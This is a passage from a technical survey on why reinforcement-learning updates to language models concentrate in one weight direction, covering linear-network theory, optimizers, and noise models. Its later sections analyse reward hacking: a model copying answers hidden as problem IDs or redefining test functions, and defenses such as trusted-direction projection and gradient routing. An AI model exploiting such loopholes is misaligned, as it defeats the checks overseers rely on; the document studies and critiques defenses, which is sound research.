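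The left singular vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, matches the proposition closely. In the unbalanced runs, 99.93% to 99.97% of its entries had the same sign. The vectors from different unbalanced runs had pairwise cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. Part of this similarity comes from the shared sign, since two unrelated vectors whose entries are spread evenly between zero and some maximum have a cosine of about 0.75.

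FADE, an adaptive method, provides further evidence. It increases the weight of failures whenever the model's entropy (the randomness of its token choices) falls below a target, so a higher target produces more imbalance. After 30,000 to 40,000 steps, the leading share was 54% with the lowest of three targets, 88% with the middle one and 91% with the highest.

Imbalance better explains why the concentration lasts than why it begins. After 500 steps, every method had a leading share above 80%, including the balanced Dr. GRPO at 91%. Balanced runs later lost much of this concentration. The early dominance may occur because wrong answers tend to be longer, which makes a sum over tokens slightly negative even with balanced advantages. SignSGD responds as strongly to a slight imbalance as to a large one. But this would not explain why the balanced runs later became less concentrated.

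The drawback is less diversity in the answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts was 60.5% for AsymGRPO with δ = 0.5, 62.5% for Dr. GRPO and 66.0% for Power. Making unsampled tokens more likely raises entropy, but the added randomness did not produce more correct solutions. The two balanced methods, Dr. GRPO and Power, differ by 3.5 points, while AsymGRPO and Dr. GRPO differ by 2, so the choice of which problems to emphasize mattered more here than the lock-in.

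This mechanism cannot explain most of the rank-1 findings in RLVR. The proposition covers only the output layer, but Cai and colleagues found leading directions throughout the attention and MLP matrices, often with balanced algorithms.

### A case with an exact solution

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, show how one direction can outgrow the others. The classical analysis is by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. Suppose that a two-layer network must learn a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, that its inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance (whitened), and that its starting weights already have the right singular vectors. The directions then never mix. If a direction has strength w in each layer, its strength in the whole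 network is m = w², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

dw/dt = w(s − w²), and therefore dm/dt = 2m(s − m).

While m is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, so a direction with a larger target grows much faster. The table tracks two directions with targets of 3 and 1, both starting at 0.01. The last column is the stronger direction's share of the energy in the network's total change.

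| Time | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Leading share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 | 98.7% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 91% |

The concentration rises, peaks when the network has learned only the stronger direction, and falls as the network learns the weaker one. The early rise resembles what Chen and colleagues measured in RLVR. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (2024) describes this pattern as incremental learning, in which singular values rise abruptly one after another.

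Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, give a recent derivation for any number of layers L. Their starting weights are balanced, meaning that neighboring layers have matching singular values and vectors. With whitened inputs and an aligned target whose nonzero singular values are all 1, the singular vectors stay constant, and each layer's singular value λ changes by

η(λ^{L−1} − λ^{2L−1})

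per step. Since the targets are equal, only the starting values can make the speeds differ. With three layers, a direction that starts at 0.2 initially grows about four times as fast as one that starts at 0.1. Depth can therefore magnify small initial differences without any difference in the data.

These results depend on the starting conditions. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), the singular vectors change during training unless the inputs are whitened and the start is aligned with the task. A small random start gives approximately the same behavior, with vectors aligning as their singular values grow, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains. RLVR of a transformer breaks every assumption of the exact solution:

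| Exact solution | RLVR of a transformer |
|---|---|
| Layers are linear | Attention, normalization and MLP layers are nonlinear |
| Weights start small and balanced | Weights start large, from pretraining, with no reason to be balanced |
| Inputs are whitened | Activations share a strong mean |
| The target is fixed and aligned with the starting weights | The model's own answers supply the training data, which change as it learns |
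| Squared error and plain gradient descent | Policy gradients and usually AdamW |

This explanation depends most on the starting weights. Exponential growth requires a direction's strength to multiply many times, but RLVR changes pretrained weights only slightly. In the two-layer equation, if w stays almost constant and far from its target, it grows at a nearly constant rate rather than exponentially, so the strong directions cannot get far ahead of the others. The theory therefore applies better to pretraining than to a short fine-tuning run.

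Some low-dimensional behavior persists in nonlinear networks. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. In its experiments, deeper MLPs trained mostly within small subspaces determined by the starting network, whether the optimizer was gradient descent, Adam or Muon. A small subspace can still contain several directions of similar strength, so these results don't imply that one direction dominates.

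### Output directions and input directions

Ye and colleagues found that rank-1 LoRA adapters matched the output side of the leading direction better than its input side. They explain this with the adapter's gradients. If the update is αabᵀ, with output vector a and input vector b, then for one token with error e and activation x,

gradient for a = α(xᵀb)e, and gradient for b = α(eᵀa)x.

The output vector moves along the errors and the input vector along the activations. Ye and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives the errors a common direction because it mainly changes which answers the model samples, whereas the activations vary with the context.

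The formulas are symmetric in the errors and the activations, so the argument depends on the errors being more alike than the activations. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in pretraining, where the activations had a strong common direction and the errors only a weak one. Reinforcement learning may differ, but Ye and colleagues did not measure the alignment of the errors separately.

LoRA's usual starting values offer a simpler explanation. The output vector starts at zero, so it consists entirely of what training has added. The input vector starts at random and keeps that random part, and it receives no gradient at the first step because eᵀa is zero.

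Studies of ordinary LoRA fit this account. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald et al., 2024) reports that training the output matrix is more effective than training the input matrix, and that a random, untrained input matrix should do nearly as well as a trained one. *IPA* (2025) compared adapters trained for 27 tasks from the same random initialization. The input matrices did not reflect the differences between tasks and worked mainly as random projections.

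A strong mean activation could explain why a random input vector is good enough. If most activations are close to x̄, then bᵀx is nearly the same number at every token for almost any b, and the adapter adds roughly the same multiple of a each time. A simple test would be to start the output vector at random and the input vector at zero, which should reverse the asymmetry if the starting values cause it.

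### How the optimizer reshapes the spectrum

The optimizer changes the gradient before adding it to the weights, which can strengthen or weaken the leading direction. Adam rescales each entry separately, and signSGD is the extreme case, where every entry becomes 1 or −1. A gradient with rows (6, 1) and (1, 2) has 93% of its energy in the leading direction. Its signs form a matrix of all ones, which raises the share to 100%. If the top-right entry is −1 instead, the leading direction has 89% of the gradient's energy. The sign matrix then has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its two directions are equally strong, so the share drops to 50%.

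Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, keeps any one direction from dominating a single-step update. As *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, it averages recent gradients into a matrix UΣVᵀ and replaces this with UVᵀ, which keeps the singular vectors and sets every singular value to 1. In practice, it repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes all the singular values toward 1. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, each direction then holds about 0.1% of the update's energy.

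The cumulative update can still have a dominant direction. Suppose one direction stays the same for 100 steps while the other 999 change at random. The steady direction reaches a strength of 100 and an energy of 10,000, while the others add about 99,900 in total, spread over the rest of the matrix. The steady direction's share of the total energy rises from 0.1% to 9%, compared with about 0.4% for noise. Muon therefore removes the advantage a direction gets from being strong in each gradient, but not the advantage it gets from recurring across steps.

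The most direct measurement comes from *Uniform Spectral Growth under Factor-wise Gradient Orthogonalization in Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2026), which compared AdamW and Muon in LoRA fine-tuning of RoBERTa and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With Muon, the singular values of the updates grew almost uniformly, and the effective rank stayed close to 8, the maximum for these adapters. But Muon acted on LoRA's two thin matrices separately, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

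*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measured the weights themselves and found that attention weights trained with Muon had a higher stable rank than those trained with Adam. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW sharply reduced the stable rank of a small language model's weights, while Muon preserved it. AdamW did not have this effect on a small image model, where it also gave better results than Muon, so the optimizer's influence depends on the task.

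*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) attributes part of the difference to AdamW building a matrix through many low-rank steps, while Muon makes a full-rank change in one step. In its experiments, equalizing all but the few largest singular values worked almost as well as full Muon. Equalizing only the largest ones was ahead of AdamW early on but later fell behind even a simple form of SGD.

None of these comparisons used RLVR. Training on the same RLVR task with AdamW and with Muon, then comparing the leading share of each update with that of noise, would show how much of the dominant direction comes from the optimizer.

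## Why would the direction persist in a clean run?

In a clean run, the direction that dominates one update seems to keep dominating later ones, although it need not. Deng and colleagues found that the leading output directions at steps 20 and 80 had a similarity of about 0.8 in nearly every type of weight matrix. The direction could persist because the average gradient hardly changes, or because a steady drift outgrows the noise. Noisy rewards might also leave only the most common patterns, and the model might stay close to where it started because it learns from its own answers. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each is still incomplete.

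### An average gradient that barely changes

If every step used the same gradient, plain gradient descent would move the weights in a straight line. Each matrix's update would always be a multiple of one matrix, so its singular vectors would not change. Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO comes close to this while the weights stay near their starting point.

Their proof uses a simplified GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, no clipping and no penalty for departing from a reference copy. For an answer a, let φ(a) be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in weight space that raises the answer's probability fastest. The gradient of the objective is

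g = E[(R − p)/s × φ(a)],

where the average runs over the model's own answers, R is the reward, p is the success rate and s = √(p(1 − p)) is the spread of the rewards. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so φ(a) averages to zero over the model's answers. Raising the probability of right answers is therefore the same as lowering that of wrong ones. At the start of training, the gradient is exactly (p/s)v_R, where v_R is the average of φ(a) over the right answers.

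The proof then needs the lazy-training assumption: when the weights move a distance ‖δ‖ from the start, no answer's gradient φ(a) changes by more than κ‖δ‖, and κ‖δ‖ stays far below 1. Under this assumption,

‖g − (p/s)v_R‖ ≤ (‖K‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖/s + 2CL‖δ‖²/s.

- The vector v_R is fixed, because it comes from the starting model.
- The factor p/s equals √(p/(1 − p)), which rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20% to 80%.
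- K is the covariance of φ(a) among right answers, so ‖K‖ is large when right answers pull the weights in different directions.
- κ limits how fast any one answer's gradient changes.
- L is the length of the longest φ(a) at the start, and C limits the curvature in how probabilities respond to the weights.

The covariance term matters because training changes which right answers are common. Suppose two right answers are equally likely and have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their average, v_R, is (1, 0). If the weights drift by (0, 0.1), the first answer becomes slightly more common than the second, and v_R becomes about (1, 0.1). It has turned almost 6 degrees toward the gradient of the answer that had become more common.

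The bound stops being informative once the error it allows is as long as (p/s)v_R, because the gradient could then point anywhere. C is at least L²/2 and v_R is no longer than L, so this happens at the latest when L‖δ‖ reaches √p. To a first approximation, no answer's log-probability can have changed by more than L‖δ‖, so a success rate that starts at 20% can reach only about 37% before the bound becomes useless. The proof contains a slightly tighter version, but it also compares an average gradient with the longest gradient of any single answer. Averages of varied gradients are usually much shorter, so both versions probably fail earlier in practice. The real error may be far smaller than the bound allows.

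A model with a single weight shows how the approximation can go wrong. The weight w sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−w}) of choosing the right answer over one wrong answer. At a success rate of 20%, the true gradient and (p/s)v_R are both 0.4. As the success rate rises to 80%, the true gradient peaks at 0.5 and returns to 0.4, but the approximation rises to 1.6. Lazy training fails here because the right answer's own gradient shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. The true gradient stays nearly constant because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, and the fixed-gradient approximation does not reproduce this near-constancy.

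Wang and colleagues assume laziness based on earlier work on fine-tuning and do not measure κ. They expect the assumption to fail in very long runs. The theorem also applies to the exact average gradient, without AdamW's rescaling, and treats all the weights as one long vector. An error that is small for the whole network could be large in a matrix that receives little of the gradient. A direct test would compute the average gradient of right answers at several checkpoints and compare the directions matrix by matrix.

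### A drift that outgrows the noise

A leading direction can also become steadier simply because steps accumulate. Suppose each step adds the same small rank-1 matrix μuvᵀ to an n by n weight matrix, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation b in every entry. After t steps the drift has strength μt, while the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of only b√t.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated how well the leading singular vector of a large noisy matrix matches a direction hidden in it. When the noise has variance 1/n per entry and the hidden direction has strength λ, the squared cosine for a square matrix is 1 − 1/λ² if λ is above 1, and zero otherwise. Rescaling the update to match gives λ² = t/t_c, and therefore

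cos²(measured direction, true direction) = 1 − t_c/t, with t_c = nb²/μ².

Before step t_c, the leading direction is pure noise, even though the drift has been present from the start. After t_c, the measured direction turns toward the true direction, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The drift can be very weak and still emerge. If a single step has a cosine of c with the drift, then t_c is about 1/(nc²). For a matrix with 2,000 rows and columns, t_c is 5 steps at a cosine of 0.01 and 20 steps at 0.005. The drift needs only 1/n of the noise's energy to stand out, because the noise spreads over all n directions while the drift occupies one. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of less than 0.03 between gradients and the dominant direction. This is therefore compatible with a direction that emerges almost at once, or with one that never does.

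Two checkpoints of one run share noise as well as drift. Pacco and Ros (2023), in *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices*, derived the overlap between leading eigenvectors for symmetric matrices of this kind. For a growing drift, their formula reduces to

similarity(t₁, t₂) = √[(1 − t_c/t₁) / (1 − t_c/t₂)],

where t₁ is the earlier step and comes after t_c. The result carries over to ordinary square matrices, because in this model the earlier update contains no information about u that the later one lacks. The table applies it to steps 20 and 80.

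| t_c | Cosine with true direction, step 20 | Cosine with true direction, step 80 | Similarity of steps 20 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 8.6 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 0.87 or less | 0 |

Even if the true direction never changes, noise in the early checkpoint could by itself produce a similarity of 0.8, the value in Deng and colleagues' clean run. A drift 22% weaker, or noise 28% stronger, would lower the similarity to 0.6, which is roughly the drop they report when the model learns to exploit its reward. A lower similarity can therefore mean that the signal is weaker relative to the noise, not that the direction has changed.

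Later checkpoints can distinguish the two. With t_c at 8.6, the similarity rises from 0.80 for steps 20 and 80 to 0.91 for steps 40 and 160, and to 0.96 for steps 80 and 320. If the direction were really turning at a steady rate, the similarity would fall over these longer intervals.

The singular values provide another check. In a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the model with t_c at 8.6 predicts that the leading direction holds about 0.6% of the energy at step 80, compared with 0.2% for pure noise. A much larger share would mean that the drift is much stronger than unstructured noise, so such noise could not explain a similarity of only 0.8. Cai and colleagues measured a leading share of 3.7% after DAPO. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that share implies a similarity of about 0.99 between the final update and the one a quarter of the way through. Deng and colleagues report similarities but no energy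 shares, so their results do not show how much of the turn in the clean run is noise. These numbers would also change if the noise were concentrated in a few directions, as real gradient noise may be.

One detail of the clean run does fit the model. The similarity fell slightly when Deng and colleagues averaged over five directions instead of one. Weaker drifts take longer to emerge (a drift half as strong takes four times as many steps), so noise should disturb them more at step 20.

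The similarity also depends on the shape of the matrix. If one side is four times as long as the other and t_c is again 8.6, the similarity between steps 20 and 80 is about 0.85 for the vector on the short side and 0.73 for the vector on the long side. In a transformer's MLP, the output is the long side of the matrices that expand the signal and the short side of the matrix that contracts it. Output directions could therefore look steadier in some types of matrix than in others, even if the drift were equally steady in all of them.

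### Noisy rewards as a filter

Wang and colleagues argue that noise makes RLVR linear. A reward for the final answer applies equally to every token, so it can penalize a correct step that comes before a mistake, or reinforce a wrong step from which the model recovers. In their account, only patterns that occur in many successful answers survive this noise, so the average gradient lies in a small subspace and hardly changes direction.

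They first tried to eliminate three other causes:

- **Small updates.** Raising the learning rate tenfold barely changed the median R² of the weights.
- **AdamW.** Training with plain SGD, without momentum or weight decay, lowered the median only slightly. Their descriptions of this run conflict, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in one place and 0.1 to 1 in another.
- **Earlier SFT.** Running GRPO directly on the Qwen3-8B base model gave the highest median of all their runs.

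These results show that neither AdamW nor a preceding SFT stage is necessary for the direction to persist. They are less conclusive about the size of the updates, because the SFT comparison used a far higher learning rate. Each test also removed only one factor, so if two factors can each keep the path straight, the tests would miss both.

As a positive test, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT. Reducing the noise in RLVR would have been more direct, but estimating each token's contribution by sampling many continuations required too much compute. In one version, they multiplied each token's loss by a random sign, which was −1 with probability q. In the other, they cut each answer at a random point and applied a single random sign to the part before the cut. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with token-level noise and to 0.568 with sequence-level noise. As they increased the token-level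 noise further, R² peaked and then declined.

Even the better result closes only about half the gap to the least linear RLVR run, at 0.732. Random signs add noise and also multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2q. With q = 0.25, this halves the model's original push toward the right answers. AdamW does not undo this, because it rescales the average and the noise together.

Slower learning can by itself make a path look straighter. For example, if a noiseless weight closes half of its remaining distance to a final value in every 7% of the run, it moves quickly and then levels off, and a line fitted to its values has an R² of 0.48. At half the speed, the rise takes up more of the run and R² is 0.74, which is a larger increase than the one in the experiment. Testing for this effect would require a control that is missing, SFT at a range of lower learning rates without random signs.

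R² declines at high noise because the average gradient is zero at q = 0.5 and the weights follow something like a random walk. Ordinary SFT already scores no higher than a random walk, so R² falls back to about where it began.

Under plain gradient descent with a fixed average gradient, weak patterns keep growing in proportion to t, and noise only delays the point at which they stand out in the SVD. Noise can therefore act as a filter that stops the model from learning rare patterns only if something else makes learning depend on the balance between signal and noise, such as AdamW's rescaling or the way early successes shape later answers. Even if the noise averages out, something like lazy training is still needed to keep the remaining gradient pointing the same way.

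The earlier evidence from *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* suggests that noise is not the main cause. In distillation, a teacher's corrections give a much richer signal than the single final reward in RLVR, and directions settled sooner, as the drift-plus-noise calculation predicts. A more direct test would repeat one RLVR run with different numbers of answers per prompt. More answers should make the path less straight if noise causes the straightness, but straighter if noise only obscures a steady drift.

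### Learning from the model's own answers

RLVR is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this keeps the model close to its starting point. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart.

Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A at 75% and B at 25%. This is the closest distribution to the original that has perfect accuracy, and its divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or 0.92. SFT on a dataset that always gives answer B would reach the same accuracy with a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3.

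Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards of 0 or 1. Among all the perfect solutions the model can represent, training converges to the one closest to the start. The proof assumes that the family of models is convex and that training alternates between reweighting the answers by reward and fitting the model to the result. Ordinary gradient steps may not converge to the closest solution. In the example, if each answer has its own adjustable score, plain policy gradients reinforce A more often because it is more common, and eventually push its probability toward 100%, where the divergence is 1.2. The model still ends up much closer to its start than after SFT on B.

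Their experiments support the broader claim. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods, none of which explicitly penalized changing the model. Two were on-policy, meaning they used the model's own answers: GRPO, and a simple form of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers. The other two, SFT and a preference method called SimPO that also learned from wrong answers, used outside answers. At the same accuracy, the on-policy methods had changed the model's output probabilities much less. Learning from wrong answers had little effect, so the smaller change appears to come from using the model's own answers.

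A model that stays close in this sense keeps giving similar answers, so the average gradient over its successful answers should change less. This would make the lazy-training explanation more plausible. Wei and colleagues also suggest that the bias toward nearby solutions may explain why RLVR updates are low-rank.

However, the link from outputs to weights is weak. In a small image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict how much a model would forget of an earlier task. The KL divergence predicted this with an R² of 0.96, but measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. Evidently, the weights of two models can move very different distances without a matching difference in behavior. The theorem also concerns where training ends, and training can change direction many times before it reaches the nearest solution. None of the experiments measured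 direction similarity.

The connection could be tested using SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, which in their results matched reinforcement learning's balance between new skill and forgetting. If closeness in outputs keeps the leading direction steady, the direction should also persist in this kind of SFT. If it turns as much as in ordinary SFT, something else must explain the persistence.

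### Ordinary reasons for the direction to change

Each explanation depends on conditions that may not hold even in a clean run. For example, Wang and colleagues assume a fixed set of prompts, and they expect a curriculum that changes the prompts in stages to produce a path of several straight segments.

The leading direction may respond to such a change late and suddenly. Suppose each of the first 40 steps adds one unit of u₁v₁ᵀ, and a new data mixture then adds one unit of u₂v₂ᵀ per step, where u₁ is perpendicular to u₂ and v₁ to v₂. The old direction remains the leading one until the two are equal at step 80. The output-side similarity to step 20 is 1 at step 79 and 0 at step 81, although the data mixture changed after step 40. If the new data used the same input pattern v₁, the output direction would turn gradually, and the similarity at step 80 would be 0.71.

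The effective mixture of problems can shift even when the dataset stays the same, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per prompt, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a signal in 99% of groups, but only 8% once the model solves it 99% of the time. Meanwhile, a hard problem whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% gives a signal in 94% of groups, up from 34%. Hard problems therefore contribute a growing share of the gradient. If easy and hard problems require different weight changes, the leading direction turns as the model masters the easy ones.

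Learning a new skill should also change the direction. The vector v_R averages over answers that succeed at the start, so a method that appears in one in 10,000 successful answers contributes almost nothing to it. If that method later accounts for half of the successes, the average gradient will be quite different. A steady direction may therefore partly reflect that the model is learning little that is new. Wang and colleagues suggest that teaching new skills may require deliberately reinforcing rare successful answers, which would probably make the path less straight.

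Other changes affect only the noise. If half the prompts stop giving a signal and the rest pull in the same direction as before, t_c doubles. In the drift-plus-noise model, doubling t_c from 8.6 lowers the similarity between steps 20 and 80 from 0.80 to 0.42, and halving the batch size has the same effect. The value of a constant learning rate doesn't affect the similarity, because it scales drift and noise equally. But raising the rate tenfold at step 40 gives the later steps nearly all the weight, so the update averages over fewer steps and the similarity falls to about 0.70, with no change in the true direction.

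## What happens to the leading direction when a model learns to exploit its reward?

The leading direction can turn for reasons unrelated to reward hacking, such as when some problems stop giving a training signal. Deng and colleagues report that it turns further when a model learns to hack its reward, and that confining training to directions learned from clean data delays the hacking. They describe their 2026 workshop paper as a preliminary study. It covers one model and one loophole, and lacks the controls needed to show whether hacking itself causes the turn.

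### One loophole and two checkpoints

Deng and colleagues used a loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The correct answer appears in front of each math problem, disguised as a problem ID. A model that copies the ID earns the full reward without solving the problem, and it can still write out plausible reasoning.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 such problems and held out another 1,498. They tracked the measured reward, which the loophole can inflate, and the true reward, the model's score when the loophole is absent. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the measured reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505 and later fell to zero, so the model could no longer solve problems without the ID.

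They then compared the leading output directions at steps 20 and 80. In the clean run, the average similarity across layers was about 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix, which corresponds to a turn of about 37 degrees. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, a turn of about 53 degrees. They also reported the lowest similarity in any layer for each type of matrix. In the hacking run, some of these minimums were below 0.1, a turn of more than 84 degrees. The minimums in the clean run were substantially higher.

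The gap between the two runs remained for the top five directions, although both runs had slightly lower similarities than before. A swap of the first two directions is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would have left the top five unchanged as a group.

The lowest values across layers are weaker evidence than the averages, because such a swap in a single matrix can determine the minimum over dozens of layers. But the averages come without error bars or repeated runs.

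### Does hacking cause the turn?

The model's task changed between the two checkpoints. At step 20 the model was probably still learning mainly to solve problems, and by step 80 it had mainly learned to copy a number from the prompt. Any new task, even a harmless one, could turn the leading direction. To show that the turn is specific to hacking, a study would need a run that switches to another legitimate task at the same point and learns it equally fast.

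The timing is also uncertain. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which used the same model and the same kind of loophole, hacking dominated by about step 20. The training settings may differ, so the step counts are not directly comparable. But if hacking had also begun by step 20 in the other study, its step-20 checkpoint would be a poor record of the clean direction.

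The clean and hacking runs may also have differed in their prompts. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained their non-hacking models on problems without the ID, and Deng and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. If they did, the two runs had different inputs from the start of training. A better comparison would keep the ID in both runs but make it a random number in the clean one, so that copying it earns no reward.

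The similarity may also have fallen because the training signal weakened. Once the model copies the ID reliably, more groups contain only correct answers, and these groups give no signal. By the earlier noise calculation, this alone could lower the similarity from 0.8 to 0.6.

Still, there is independent evidence that hacking and honest answers move the weights in different directions. For each answer, Wang, Pham and colleagues computed the gradient that would make it more probable, using small LoRA adapters in five layers. They compressed each gradient with a fixed random projection, scaled it to length 1 and sorted the results into two clusters. A language model, standing in for a human expert, then labeled each cluster after reading 16 of its answers. On the math problems, this method identified hacking answers from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking dominated. Answer length and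 gradient size did not clearly separate the two groups.

This result supports the idea behind the rotation, because gradients that differ in direction should eventually turn the cumulative update. It does not show that the leading direction of a matrix turns, or that this happens only when a model hacks its reward.

### Confining training to trusted directions

Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent hacking by restricting where the gradient can point. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), has four steps:

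1. Train the model on clean data for a small number of supervised steps.
2. Compute the SVD of each matrix's update and keep its first K left singular vectors, the output directions, as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Give each direction a weight equal to its singular value divided by the sum of the K singular values, α_i = σ_i/(σ₁ + … + σ_K).
4. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient G with UAUᵀG, where A is a diagonal matrix of these weights.

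For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, the first responding to the text of the problem and the second to the ID. The clean phase gives the trusted output direction u = (0.6, 0.8), and K is 1, so u has weight 1. A later gradient has rows (3, 4) and (4, −3). Multiplying it on the left by uᵀ gives (5, 0), and multiplying that on the left by u gives a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). The first column is unchanged because it already pointed along u. The second column, which would have taught the layer to respond to the ID, is now zero because it was perpendicular to u.

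The method would not have helped if the gradient's rows had been (3, 3) and (4, 4). Both columns would then point along u, so the projection would leave them unchanged and the layer would learn to respond to the ID. TDGA restricts how an update can change a layer's output, but not which inputs trigger that change. A hack can therefore still develop if it produces the same kind of output as honest work.

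A larger K includes more directions but shrinks the gradient along each one. If the first two singular values are 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary projection would give both directions a weight of 1.

The optimizer may also loosen the restriction to the trusted subspace. Deng and colleagues do not name their optimizer, but AdamW would rescale each entry after the projection, which moves the step partly outside the subspace. In the extreme case of signSGD, a step along u becomes a step along the signs of u. If u has many, normally distributed entries, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.8.

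The table shows the true reward for TDGA and three alternatives. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) favors solutions where small changes to the weights increase the loss only slightly.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
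| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With one answer to each of 1,498 problems, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. The difference after two epochs is far too large to be sampling error, but the differences among the three versions of TDGA are small enough that these results can't show which K is best.

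TDGA may only delay hacking. If the reported batch sizes count answers, an epoch (one pass through the data) takes about 95 steps, so the last column describes the models near step 190. The versions with K = 5 and K = 10 stayed free of hacking until step 200, just beyond that point. With K = 1, the measured reward did not reach the hacking level in 400 steps.

The restricted models may also have learned little. Their true reward barely changed between the first and second epochs, and the table omits the starting model's score. A model with frozen weights would also have a steady true reward and never learn to hack. The restricted models' peaks are slightly higher than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the supervised phase could account for that.

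### Clean data and missing controls

The clean phase gives TDGA information that the other methods lack. A fairer baseline would go through the same supervised phase and then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, or mix the clean examples into the later training. If either baseline delayed hacking as much as TDGA does, the benefit would come from the data rather than the projection.

The similarity of 0.8 describes how well a direction persisted within a clean reinforcement learning run, but TDGA takes its clean directions from a supervised phase. Deng and colleagues do not report how closely the two sets of directions agree. This agreement should be measured, because SFT and RLVR updates behave so differently in other studies.

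The most important missing control is a subspace of equal rank that is unrelated to clean math. TDGA with K = 1 allows only one output direction per matrix, a severe restriction whatever the direction. Under plain gradient descent, the method resembles training a LoRA adapter of rank K with a frozen output side. Such a small adapter might start exploiting its reward later only because it learns more slowly.

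A random subspace can serve as a control if its gradient is rescaled to the same length as the trusted one. In a layer with 2,000 outputs, a random direction captures on average only 0.05% of the gradient's energy, or about 2% of its length. Without rescaling, a model trained with plain gradient descent would hardly learn anything, so it would hardly hack. A placebo subspace, obtained by running the supervised phase on unrelated text or on text with scrambled words, would be even more informative. Scrambled text gave highly concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments.

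An informal 2026 experiment on gradient routing shows why a placebo matters. Gradient routing sends the gradients of suspected hacks into a separate part of the model, and the developer deletes that part after training. In this experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could cheat on programming problems by redefining the function that tested its code. A direction in the model's internal activity determined which answers had their gradients routed.

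| Direction used for routing | Share of answers that hacked |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32% |
| Hacking versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9% |

The irrelevant contrast between vampires and werewolves classified hacking as well as the real one. To save time, the experimenter had added hacking answers from another source to the early batches, while the honest answers came from the model itself. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources. Once the experimenter fixed this flaw, none of the directions obtained without labeled answers classified hacking well.

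These tests used only 32 problems and concerned directions in activations instead of weight updates, so they do not show that TDGA's directions are arbitrary. But if the experiment had compared the hacking direction only with a random one, the difference between 0% and 9% would have looked like modest evidence for the hacking direction.

Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training at an early checkpoint, collected the model's correct answers, and fine-tuned it on a subset that their method classified as honest. They also fine-tuned it on a random subset, to separate the effect of identifying honest answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. True accuracy on the math problems rose from 30.5% to 37.1% with their method and to 32.0% with random selection. In a coding task, it rose from 19.6% to 23.3% with their method but fell to 15.9% with random selection.

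### What a delay can prove

Many unrelated changes can delay hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks. The onset varied with the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems. More answers per problem could make hacking start earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the hack by chance.

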